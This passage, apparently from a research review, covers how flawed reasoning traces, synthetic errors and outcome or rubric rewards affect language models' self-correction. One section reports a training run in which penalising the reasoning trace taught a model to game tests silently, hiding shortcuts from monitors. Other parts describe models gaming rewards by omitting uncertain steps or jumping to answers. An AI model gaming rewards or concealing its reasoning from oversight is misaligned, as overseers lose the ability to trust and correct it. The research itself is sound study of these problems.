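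In many of these failures, Qwen announced the mistake and then wrote it again. The researchers report that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of the cases it failed to correct, but also that a model which announces a mistake without correcting it almost always repeats it. These claims are hard to reconcile for Qwen on multiplication, where it announced but did not correct 38% of the natural mistakes, or nearly two thirds of its failures. The repetition persisted when the model sampled its text more randomly.

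### Why matching the errors was not enough

The researchers first studied the errors that fine-tuned models make in multiplication, then set the program to insert the same types, such as wrongly carried digits. Given 10,000 tries, the program reproduced at least 95% of each model's natural errors digit for digit. The researchers conclude that the remaining mismatch is in the context. The program can produce the right kind of error, but it does not place errors at the steps where the model itself would go wrong.

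The clean copy of Qwen solved 92% of the seven-step multiplication problems, which implies that it got roughly 99% of individual steps right. Mistakes inserted at random therefore fall almost entirely on steps that Qwen can already do. To correct one, it only has to ignore the written number and calculate as usual. A natural mistake occurs where calculating as usual gives the wrong number, so redoing the step will probably give that number again, which would explain the repetition.

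The researchers also considered whether recovery failed because checking a step is as hard as doing it. This is plausible for multiplication, but recovery also failed on Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one.

The researchers cite Kumar and colleagues (2024), who also found that a mismatch between the mistakes in stored training data and a model's own mistakes led to poor self-correction. Kumar and colleagues responded by using reinforcement learning, so that the model practises on its own attempts. The researchers tried another remedy, having a language model write more realistic mistakes, but the model often wrote that it was making a mistake or produced implausible ones.

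### Whether the two results conflict

| | Ye and colleagues | *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained small model | Existing model of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Amount of training | At least 51 million text sequences | About 40,000 examples |
| Mistake | Starting a step too early | Wrong calculation or Sudoku move |
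| Main measure | Fully valid solutions | Right answers, and recovery after a mistake |
| Result | Up to 17 points higher on the longest problems | 0 to about 10 points higher, with poor recovery from natural mistakes |

Both teams inserted random mistakes, so random insertion alone cannot explain the different outcomes. The type of mistake does not fully explain them either. Half of the inserted Sudoku mistakes broke a rule, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number. The second kind is much like starting on a quantity before it can be calculated, but Qwen announced only 8% of the Sudoku mistakes it made on its own.

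The amount of training is a more likely explanation. Ye and colleagues used over a thousand times as many sequences, enough for the random mistakes to include many that the model was inclined to make. Their success with fine-tuning all the weights also suggests that a model first trained on clean data can still learn from retry data if there is enough of it. Neither study varied the amount of data to test this.

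The results may also conflict less than they appear to, because Ye and colleagues never measured how often their models recovered from natural mistakes. The Sudoku results show that accuracy can rise without much recovery. Qwen gained about ten points, but it immediately recovered from 8% of its natural mistakes. Those recoveries could account for at most eight points, even if the clean copy had failed every puzzle and each recovery had led to a solution. At least some of the gain probably came from better first attempts, and the same could be true on iGSM. Cutting off the iGSM models' traces after a natural mistake would show how much they had learned about recovery.

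### Real mistakes with written corrections

Developers can avoid artificial mistakes by collecting wrong solutions from models. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) gathered failed solutions from several models and had GPT-4 identify the wrong step, explain it and finish the solution correctly. They checked 50 corrections by hand and rated 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor. During training, they included the failed solution in the question, so the model learned to write only the correction.

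"Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner" added about 13,000 corrections to a training set of 32,000 ordinary solutions. LLaMA-2-70B, the strongest of the five models tested, rose from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 25.0% on the harder MATH problems. Some of this gain came from having more data, since the advantage on GSM8K shrank to 1.4 points when the comparison model got extra ordinary solutions to match the number of training tokens. That is about 18 of the 1,319 test problems, and each score is the best of 20 checkpoints, so the effect is small and not very certain.

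The models wrote no corrections during the tests, so the experiment does not show that they learned to recover from mistakes. Explanations of mistakes may simply be useful extra material about the problems. The mistakes also came from a mixture of models, not specifically from the one being trained.

One result does agree with the iGSM experiments. When An and colleagues generated corrections for thousands of new questions, fine-tuning all of a model's weights improved it substantially, but a low-rank method improved it only slightly. Teaching correction appears to require larger changes to a model than low-rank methods usually make.

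### Training only on the correction

Masking the mistakes made no difference to the average score when Ye and colleagues trained all the weights. It helped in two experiments with more natural traces, where the masked text was much longer than the quantity names that Ye and colleagues masked.

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* masks wrong first answers during training. Removing the mask lowered Qwen2.5-3B's scores on every benchmark tested. Whole wrong solutions are probably more harmful to copy than the names in retry data. They are fluent and often follow a recognisable wrong method, so their errors may be less random.

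Even with the mask, this fine-tuning did not reliably improve accuracy. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 43.6% to 39.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.1% to 26.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, while it rose from 24.7% to 29.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet all three models became better at judging their own answers. Qwen2.5-7B's judgements on mathematics problems were right 56% of the time before fine-tuning and 72% afterwards. As on iGSM, detecting mistakes was easier to teach than solving problems.

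Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *Model Sees but Does Not Learn* (2026), masked much more. They took long DeepSeek-R1 traces, used another model to find the last self-check in each, inserted "Wait!" there, and trained only on the text that followed. They masked 12,000 of their 20,000 examples this way. The other 8,000 had no self-check and were left unmasked. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent.

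| Training | GSM8K | MATH | AMC'23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 46.5 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuning without masking | 78.2 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| Fine-tuning with masking | 83.1 | 71.3 | 58.7 |

Masking raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by about five points on each test. Jang and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping the model from learning wrong steps, but their mask covers everything before the final check, and most of that text may well be correct. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* reports that over 90% of the revisions it examined in reasoning models' long traces did not change whether the answer was correct. If the DeepSeek-R1 traces are similar, most of the final checks confirm an answer instead of correcting one.

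The gain could therefore come from training on a short, clean ending. A comparison that masked only the wrong steps, or an equal amount of correct text, would distinguish between these explanations.

Jang and colleagues also added a "Wait!" during the tests to make the models think for longer. This raised the masked model's scores by 1.1 to 2.3 points, while the unmasked model's scores changed by −0.9 to +0.6. Jang and colleagues interpret the masked model's gains as genuine re-evaluation. But that model had trained on a useful ending after each "Wait!", so it may only have learned to write such an ending when the word appears.

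### Imitating the words before using the method

A model can learn the words that accompany a correction before it learns to correct mistakes. Ren and colleagues tracked Qwen3-14B-Base over 640 training updates on about 20,000 long mathematics traces with correct answers. These traces contain natural backtracking but no inserted mistakes. The table gives averages over three runs, with response length in tokens.

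| Updates | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 length | LiveCodeBench accuracy | LiveCodeBench length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 1,100 | 37.5% | 800 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 22,700 | 15.5% | 14,700 |
| 40 | 88.1% | 7,300 | 38.6% | 21,400 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 5,300 | 54.5% | 12,600 |

After 20 updates, the model wrote about twenty times as much on MATH500 as before training and solved fewer problems. Accuracy then recovered and the responses became shorter.

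In one run, Ren and colleagues counted words and phrases associated with backtracking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "try again". On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, these were absent before training. They peaked at about 18 per 1,000 tokens after 40 updates, then fell to about 8 in correct responses and 10 in wrong ones by the end of training. The model was most accurate well after its use of these words peaked.

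On one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates derives an equation it cannot solve, writes several times that it is stuck, and continues until it runs out of space. After 640 updates, it makes an arithmetic error, solves the problem by a second method, finds that the results disagree, and returns to the wrong step to fix it. Although this is only one example, it is the most direct evidence that real backtracking appears late, because the word counts don't show whether a "wait" is empty or part of a useful correction.

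Smaller models improved less from the same traces. Qwen3-1.7B-Base gained little or nothing on any benchmark, and its responses stayed long. On one number theory problem, it said dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers, and stopped only when it reached the length limit. Ren and colleagues also compared how well the two trained models predicted 11 of the training traces. The 14-billion-parameter model's largest advantage was on words that mark a change of direction, such as "alternatively", "wait" and "check". The smaller model had learned how to do the local calculations better than when to reconsider them.

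Brief fine-tuning could therefore make traces with corrections look less useful than they are. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* trained for one pass through about 7,000 examples, with a much lower learning rate than Ren and colleagues used. The two Qwen models may have got worse because training stopped during the early dip. This is uncertain because the two sets of traces have different formats.

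Learning to correct mistakes in one subject can also help a model in others. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long traces from Countdown, a game of reaching a target number. The traces consist largely of trial, error and checking, and training on them raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 77.8% to 91.5%. Training on mathematics solutions without the exploratory part raised it only to 82.4%. The Countdown traces are also longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of backtracking, but it shows that the benefit does not depend on mathematical content.

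### Inherited branching

Traces that often change direction can also teach a model to give up on ideas too soon. This may be why models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 did worse than models trained on traces from gpt-oss-120b in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, although both sets of traces had correct answers to the same roughly 500,000 problems. A language model sorted the steps in the traces into four types: proposing an idea, deducing something from it, verifying and backtracking.

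Proposals made up 33.3% of the steps in the DeepSeek traces and 22.5% in the gpt-oss traces. Another proposal immediately followed a proposal 53% of the time in the DeepSeek traces, compared with 34% in the gpt-oss traces. Qwen3-8B was more likely to follow one proposal with another after training on the DeepSeek traces than after training on the gpt-oss traces. The DeepSeek-trained version also sometimes returned to ideas it had already ruled out. Average accuracy differed between the two training sets by about 5 points for three of the four base models and by 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

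To test whether the branching was responsible, the researchers ranked the DeepSeek traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively". They then trained students on the traces with the least branching and, as a control, on the same number of traces with the most. The table gives the students' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with a limit on response length.

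| Student and limit | All traces | Least-branching 90% | Most-branching 90% | Least-branching 50% | Most-branching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 57.4 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | 49.5 | 51.3 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens | 54.9 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

Removing the traces with the most branching helped in every case, even though the student models trained on fewer examples. The control groups make it unlikely that the smaller dataset itself caused the improvement. Trace length does not explain it either. Removing the longest 20% of traces lowered the averages by 2.9 to 6.5 points, perhaps because the longest traces cover the hardest problems.

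These results do not show that corrections are harmful. Proposals and deductions make up over 95% of the steps in both sets of traces, which leaves less than 5% for verification and backtracking together. The filter mainly removed traces that move from one idea to the next without working any of them out. In a separate test, deleting a random tenth of the steps from every trace hardly affected models trained on DeepSeek's traces but clearly hurt those trained on gpt-oss's, which suggests that many of DeepSeek's steps contribute little to the solution. Retry data contains no such detours, because each mistake ends before the calculation starts and the correct step follows immediately.

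## Reinforcement learning when some steps are flawed

A program or another model selects the mistakes in retry data. In outcome-reward reinforcement learning, the mistakes come from the model's own attempts, and the reward for the final answer determines which of them become more common.

### How an answer reward treats each kind of error

In the pens example, GRPO penalized the true steps around a fatal error and rewarded a false step that the model had silently repaired. Over many attempts, the effect on a way of reasoning depends on how often it leads to the right answer. Suppose the model solves a question in a share p of its attempts, and attempts that use a certain pattern of reasoning succeed in a share s. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average advantage of those attempts in a large group is

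$$\mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{s-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Reinforcement learning makes a reasoning pattern more likely if the pattern succeeds more often than the model's average attempt, whether or not its steps are valid. In a hypothetical case where the model solves a question in 54% of its attempts, a pattern with invalid steps would still become more likely if it succeeded more than 54% of the time.

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Right answers | Average advantage |
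|---|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 40% | 95% | +0.82 |
| Minor flaw | 20% | 80% | +0.52 |
| Serious error | 40% | 0% | −1.08 |

Training reinforces the minor flaw here because most of the alternatives are worse. The flaw's advantage turns negative only when the model solves the question more than 80% of the time, and by then training discourages it only weakly. If the flaw never affected the answer, attempts containing it would get the same advantage as sound ones, and the reward would favor neither. This is the main way that outcome rewards could teach a model to tolerate careless steps.

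The same arithmetic can be read more optimistically. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) argues that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning because sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones. In the example, the two kinds of flawed attempt together succeed 27% of the time, well below the average, so their combined advantage is negative. The paper measures progress with CoT-Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and reasoning rated sound by another model. On competition problems, a model trained with outcome rewards stayed ahead of its base model on this measure even for large K, although the base model caught up when only answers counted.

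The argument holds for flawed reasoning on average, but training mainly discourages errors that make the answer wrong. A model could therefore write many more sound solutions after training, while the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stays the same.

### Flawed positives during training

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such flaws are. Three models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters attempted mathematics problems, and Qwen3-32B checked the attempts with right answers for invalid steps. Between 20% and 40% of these attempts were flawed positives.

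They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed positives stayed at about 30%. This is compatible with the evidence from Wen and colleagues. If accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with the share of flawed positives fixed at 30%, sound solutions would triple from 14% to 42% of all attempts, and flawed positives would triple from 6% to 18%.

Ding and colleagues describe flawed positives as stepping stones, which help a model early in training and hold it back later. Part of their evidence is that flawed positives were most common on problems that a model rarely solved. They use a model's success rate on a problem as a stand-in for how far its learning has progressed. But this evidence compares hard and easy problems at one moment. It suggests that flaws should become rarer as accuracy improves, which did not happen in the training run.

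Better evidence comes from a trial in which flawed positives received the same negative reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first than one trained with outcome rewards, then overtook it on AIME 2024. Rewarding right answers with flawed derivations does seem to help the model learn early in training.

### A penalty that changes sign

Ding and colleagues propose FAPO, a method designed to keep the early benefit. It gives a reward of 1 for a right answer with sound steps, 0 for a flawed positive and −1 for a wrong answer. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, a flawed positive has a positive advantage while wrong attempts outnumber sound ones, and a negative advantage once sound attempts outnumber wrong ones. The table shows these advantages for groups of eight attempts.

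| Group | Reward | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | Answer only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | FAPO | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | Answer only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | FAPO | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

The penalty requires a judge to check every solution with a right answer during training. Qwen3-32B is too slow for that, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on its labels. The judge's reward depended on whether its verdict was right and, for flawed positives, on how close it came to locating the step with the first error. On a test set of solutions with right answers, 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, and it caught 91.4% of the flawed ones.

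The table compares two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with outcome rewards and one with FAPO. GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last two columns give the share of right answers in which Qwen3-32B found a flaw.

| Test | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed, answer only | Flawed, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
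| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Qwen3-32B counted these flaws and had also labelled the judge's training data, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that Qwen3-32B would pass. Ding and colleagues therefore checked 20 correct answers per test from each model by hand. They found flaws in 15 of 60 answers after outcome-reward training and in 9 of 60 after FAPO. This agrees with Qwen3-32B's counts, though the sample is too small to show how large the effect is. The remaining flaws were mostly on the multiple-choice questions, where a guess is often right.

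A test of different settings weakens the case for rewarding flawed positives early. Using the 7-billion-parameter model, Ding and colleagues varied when the penalty starts to discourage flawed positives, and discouraging them sooner gave better results. The model scored 34.6 when sound attempts had to outnumber wrong ones two to one before the penalty did so, 36.8 when the numbers had to be equal, and 39.6 when half as many sound attempts as wrong ones were enough. Outcome rewards alone gave 32.1. However, the penalty strengths listed for two of these runs do not match the paper's formula, so it is unclear which penalties the model received.

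FAPO may also discourage solutions that make an error and then correct it. The judge is instructed to find the earliest paragraph that contains an error, with no exception for errors the solution later retracts. Ding and colleagues state that self-correction can count as a kind of flawed positive when a right answer depends heavily on it. During training, FAPO's solutions became shorter than the comparison model's, which Ding and colleagues interpret as a shift from correcting mistakes to solving problems directly. Solving directly is more efficient on problems the model can solve without mistakes, but nobody tested whether the model had become worse at recovering from mistakes.

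They also tried rewarding the share of steps that came before the first detected error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps and leave out the rest. Its accuracy improved at first and then stalled. A trace with gaps can contain fewer false statements than a complete one, so a reward that counts errors can favour leaving steps out.

### Miracle steps

A model can also reach a right answer without showing a derivation. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with outcome rewards and classified the resulting model's flawed positives. Four annotators examined its solutions to problems from four mathematics tests and agreed on six types.

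| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests three cases and asserts the rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes confused steps, then the right value without justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
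| Irrelevant error | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Many of these errors are omissions. For example, a solution that divides by x without checking that x is nonzero may contain no false statements, and a reader could fix it with one sentence. Only the irrelevant errors closely resemble the local errors that experimenters plant in training data.

One solution contains several types of flawed step. The problem asks for every pair of functions that satisfies a given equation. The model tries two pairs and rejects both, then proposes the right pair without explaining where it came from. It checks the pair only for n = 1 and declares it a solution for all n. While trying to show that no other pair works, it makes an algebraic mistake that happens not to matter. The inadequate check is a worse flaw than the unexplained guess, because guessing a solution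 and then testing it is a legitimate method.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the test. It was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other types of flaw. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

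The model can therefore often reach the answer, or come close to it, without writing steps. Mang and colleagues think memory of problems seen in pretraining is a likely cause, but they present the link as a correlation. A model could also use features of the question to narrow down the answer. In either case the written steps did not produce the answer, so these traces are probably unfaithful as well as invalid. An outcome reward reinforces jumping to the answer as strongly as deriving it.

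Larger models of 2025 had the same problem. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their own model had solved only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They chose the problems to provoke such flaws, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

### Scoring the solution against a rubric

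Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric listing what any valid solution must establish. A rubric might require checking the domain of a function, or justifying a general claim with more than examples. A reward model with 4 billion parameters then scores each attempt from 0 to 10 against the rubric.

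The score was a more accurate indicator of flawed positives than the alternatives tested. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model given only a list of the flaw types and 0.38 for a general step-scoring model. Still, 17.6% of solutions with the top score of 10 were flawed.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward and gave both models up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024.

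| Reward during training | At least one right answer | At least one right answer with sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% |

For the model trained on answers, the first measure kept rising with more attempts, while the second levelled off at around 64. The additional attempts mostly added lucky or unsupported answers. This complicates the reply from Wen and colleagues, because outcome rewards can yield more sound solutions than the untrained model produces and still leave a 31-point gap between right answers and justified ones.

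Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the reward model, and judged whether the final solutions were sound. Mang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human experts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. The higher share of right answers does not depend on Gemini's judgements. But the rubrics may have carried some of Gemini's mathematical knowledge into training, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the rubrics from that of a strong teacher.

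Rubric rewards also changed which flaws were common.

| Type of flaw | Cases, answer reward | Cases, rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Irrelevant error | 67 | 118 |

Irrelevant errors became more common, probably because the model wrote out more of each derivation and so had more chances to make mistakes. A reader who counted false lines might therefore rate the new traces as worse, although they leave out far fewer of the steps that justify the answer.

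### Credit for single steps in wrong solutions

FAPO and the rubric method change the reward of a whole attempt, so a wrong step still gets the same weight as the good steps around it. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data* (Setlur et al., 2024) gives each step its own credit. It estimates how often the model reaches the right answer if it continues from a given point. The credit for a step is how much adding the step changes that success rate.

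In the pens problem, suppose the model succeeds 70% of the time from the question alone, 20% after writing "4 × 6 = 26", and 19% after continuing "26 − 5 = 21" (these rates are invented). The multiplication gets a credit of −50 points and the subtraction −1. Almost all of the penalty goes to the step that introduced the error, and training no longer penalizes the subtraction for using the wrong product. The model can then learn from a wrong solution which steps to avoid and which to keep.

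Setlur and colleagues used these credits to build pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one helpful and one harmful, and trained the model to prefer the helpful one. They found that this improved accuracy as much as training on eight times as many correct synthetic solutions. Training only on solutions with correct answers can reinforce irrelevant or faulty steps in those solutions, and training against the harmful steps in the pairs helps the model unlearn such steps.

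The method still judges each step by how it changes the chance of a correct final answer. If the model usually repairs "4 × 6 = 26" by going back to the question, its success rate after the error might be 68%, and the false line would get a credit of only −2 points. Credit based on outcomes therefore locates errors that lead to wrong answers well, but it barely penalizes errors that are harmless or silently repaired, which outcome rewards already tolerate.

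In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) try to close this gap for models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Such a model can succeed by luck, giving the right answer even though a search returned the wrong documents. Their method builds a tree of possible searches and answers for each question, with up to three alternatives at every point. The value of a step is the average quality of the answers that follow from it, plus 0.3 if a judge model considers the step sound and supported by the documents. The model then trains on 15,877 pairs of alternative steps, learning to prefer the one with the higher value.

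Kim and colleagues kept the steps after a mistake when they trained the judge. Earlier methods often discard everything after the first error, but a model can follow a bad search with a good one. Labeling each step separately lets the judge mark the later search as good without doing the same for the mistake.

The trained model gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time, averaged over five question-answering tests. A version trained only on the quality of the answers, without the judge's verdicts, scored 32.7%. The gain depends on how much weight the verdicts get.

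| Weight of the judge's verdict | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers | 32.7% | 34.5% | 31.4% | 33.4% |

At a weight of 0.5, the model did worse with the judge than without it, and the scores follow no clear trend. A difference of 1.8 points between two of these settings is weak evidence that checking steps helps. The judge's training labels are also unreliable for written reasoning, the kind of step this report mostly covers. In an independent check, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with 91% of the labels for answers and 77% for searches, but only 56% for written reasoning, which is little better than chance.

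Kim and colleagues also compared their model with Search-R1, which learned from final answers, on questions where the first search failed and a later one succeeded. Their model gave exact answers more often on all five tests, for example 52.8% against 47.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They take this as evidence that it recovers better from failed searches. But on the same test, their model led by 12.1 points when the first search had succeeded, more than twice its lead after a failure. The model seems to be better at using documents in general, and these figures give no evidence of a special skill in recovering.

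### Starting from a planted mistake

Another way to train recovery is to begin each attempt with an error and reward the model if it still reaches the right answer. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B. They adapted the idea from RECAP, which trains models to recover from unsafe lines of thought.

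Each flawed prefill is a single opening step with either a calculation error, such as a dropped term, or a reasoning error, such as a misapplied rule. In one example, the prefill gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, with the fraction upside down. The model continues from there, and GRPO rewards only the final answer. The model has to work out for itself how to correct a mistake it didn't make, whereas fine-tuning on retry data shows it corrections to copy.

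Amjith and colleagues tested each model on 100 problems with no prefill and on 100 with a flawed one.

| Training | Clean problems | Flawed prefills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Clean problems only | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Training on both reasoning and calculation errors gave the same accuracy on clean problems as ordinary training, and five points more on flawed prefills. Ordinary training raised accuracy on clean problems by ten points but did not improve recovery. Amjith and colleagues suggest that training only on clean problems teaches a model to continue confidently from whatever it reads, as the theory of copying and recomputing would predict. They also suggest that models learn more from reasoning errors than from calculation errors because they have to judge whether a rule applies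 instead of redoing a sum.

The differences are too small to support these explanations. On 100 problems, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the advantage of reasoning errors over calculation errors is two problems. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the overlapping error bars rule out strong conclusions about flawed prefills. Training was also short, at 150 updates, and used only two attempts per problem. A pair of attempts that are both right or both wrong gives GRPO no training signal.

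Even a larger effect would not show how the model recovers. The model is prompted to correct any errors it notices, but it gets the same reward whether it points out the wrong formula or silently ignores it and starts again from the question. Rewarding recovery could therefore increase silent repairs as easily as open corrections. Amjith and colleagues recorded the traces but did not report how often each happened.

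### What earlier fine-tuning leaves for reinforcement learning

Many models go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so flawed traces can also affect where reinforcement learning starts. Misra and colleagues showed that accuracy can recover almost completely after fine-tuning on false school-maths solutions. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar tolerance on puzzles, but also a case where it fails.

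They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on eight kinds of puzzle, one model for each. They collected these models' solutions to new puzzles and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Then they fine-tuned one copy of the original model on the right solutions and another on the wrong ones, and trained both with reinforcement learning. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, fine-tuning first on wrong solutions changed the final accuracy in the same direction as fine-tuning first on right ones, on every puzzle they could compare except one. They couldn't compare the two on Sudoku because the model never produced a right solution.

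The result was very different when Cai and colleagues paired well-formed solutions with the wrong puzzles. On two of the three puzzles they tested, the reward rose negligibly in the first 60 to 80 updates of reinforcement learning and then stopped rising. Each trace was intact and ended in the right answer to a different puzzle.

This is probably because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reinforce. A model trained on wrong solutions to the right puzzles still learns to use the numbers or rules it is given, so it will sometimes succeed. A model trained on mismatched pairs learns to ignore the question, so its answers are almost never right. The maze and iGSM experiments with swapped traces kept each question's own final answer. Here the answers were swapped along with the traces, so no part of the output was connected to the question.

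Cai and colleagues also varied the number of corrected errors in the traces used for fine-tuning. A program solved each puzzle and inserted a fixed number of detours, in which the trace enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid point and continues. The table gives accuracy after reinforcement learning. "Few" means one detour, "some" means two (five for Sudoku), and "many" means three (ten for Sudoku).

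| Puzzle and model | None | Few | Some | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |

On ARC-1D, where the model has to find the rule that transforms a row of cells, detours only lowered accuracy. On Countdown, one detour was best for every model tested, and on Sudoku, five or ten were best. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder search problems need more backtracking. The two scores of zero on Sudoku show that single runs can fail completely, so the exact number of detours matters less than the broad pattern. Three puzzles are also a small basis for a rule about difficulty.

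The training text may explain the poor results with many detours on Countdown. Every trace in a set contains the same number of wrong turns, so a model can learn to take, for example, three wrong turns before solving even an easy puzzle. Reinforcement learning could remove this habit, but only where shorter solutions succeed more often, because an outcome reward does not penalize a needless detour that leaves the final answer correct.

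### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

FAPO and rubric rewards both depend on what the model writes, and are meant to make the written steps valid. But a penalty on the text can also teach a model to stop writing down something it still does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google, when a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of doing the task, was also applied to its reasoning trace.

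The measurements appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

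If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, these figures together imply that silent shortcuts became about four times as common, while the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop in related words would then mostly reflect traces that discussed a shortcut more briefly. Someone who monitored the traces by searching for those words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

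Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout that run, so penalizing the reasoning text probably caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The danger is probably smaller for mathematical derivations, because a judge can ask for missing steps and reject a solution that lacks them, whereas a trace that omits the model's intention to game a test can look complete. But when Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for its share of correct steps, it also learned to leave out the steps it was unsure of, which are the ones a reader would most want to check for errors.

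## How trained models respond to wrong steps

Researchers can also test recovery in a model that is already trained. They take a trace in which the model solved a problem correctly, introduce an error into one step, delete everything after it and have the model continue. The model may carry the error forward, or correct it with or without acknowledging it.

These tests show how a model responds to wrong steps, but they don't by themselves show which training data caused that response. Two finished models that respond differently to the same error usually also differ in size, architecture and most of their training.

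### Early and late errors

Jia and Mu ran this test on Gemma-2-9B-IT, using problems from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They changed a number or an operator in the GSM8K traces. In the MMLU and BBH traces, they inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option is the answer. The test produced 21,238 continuations.

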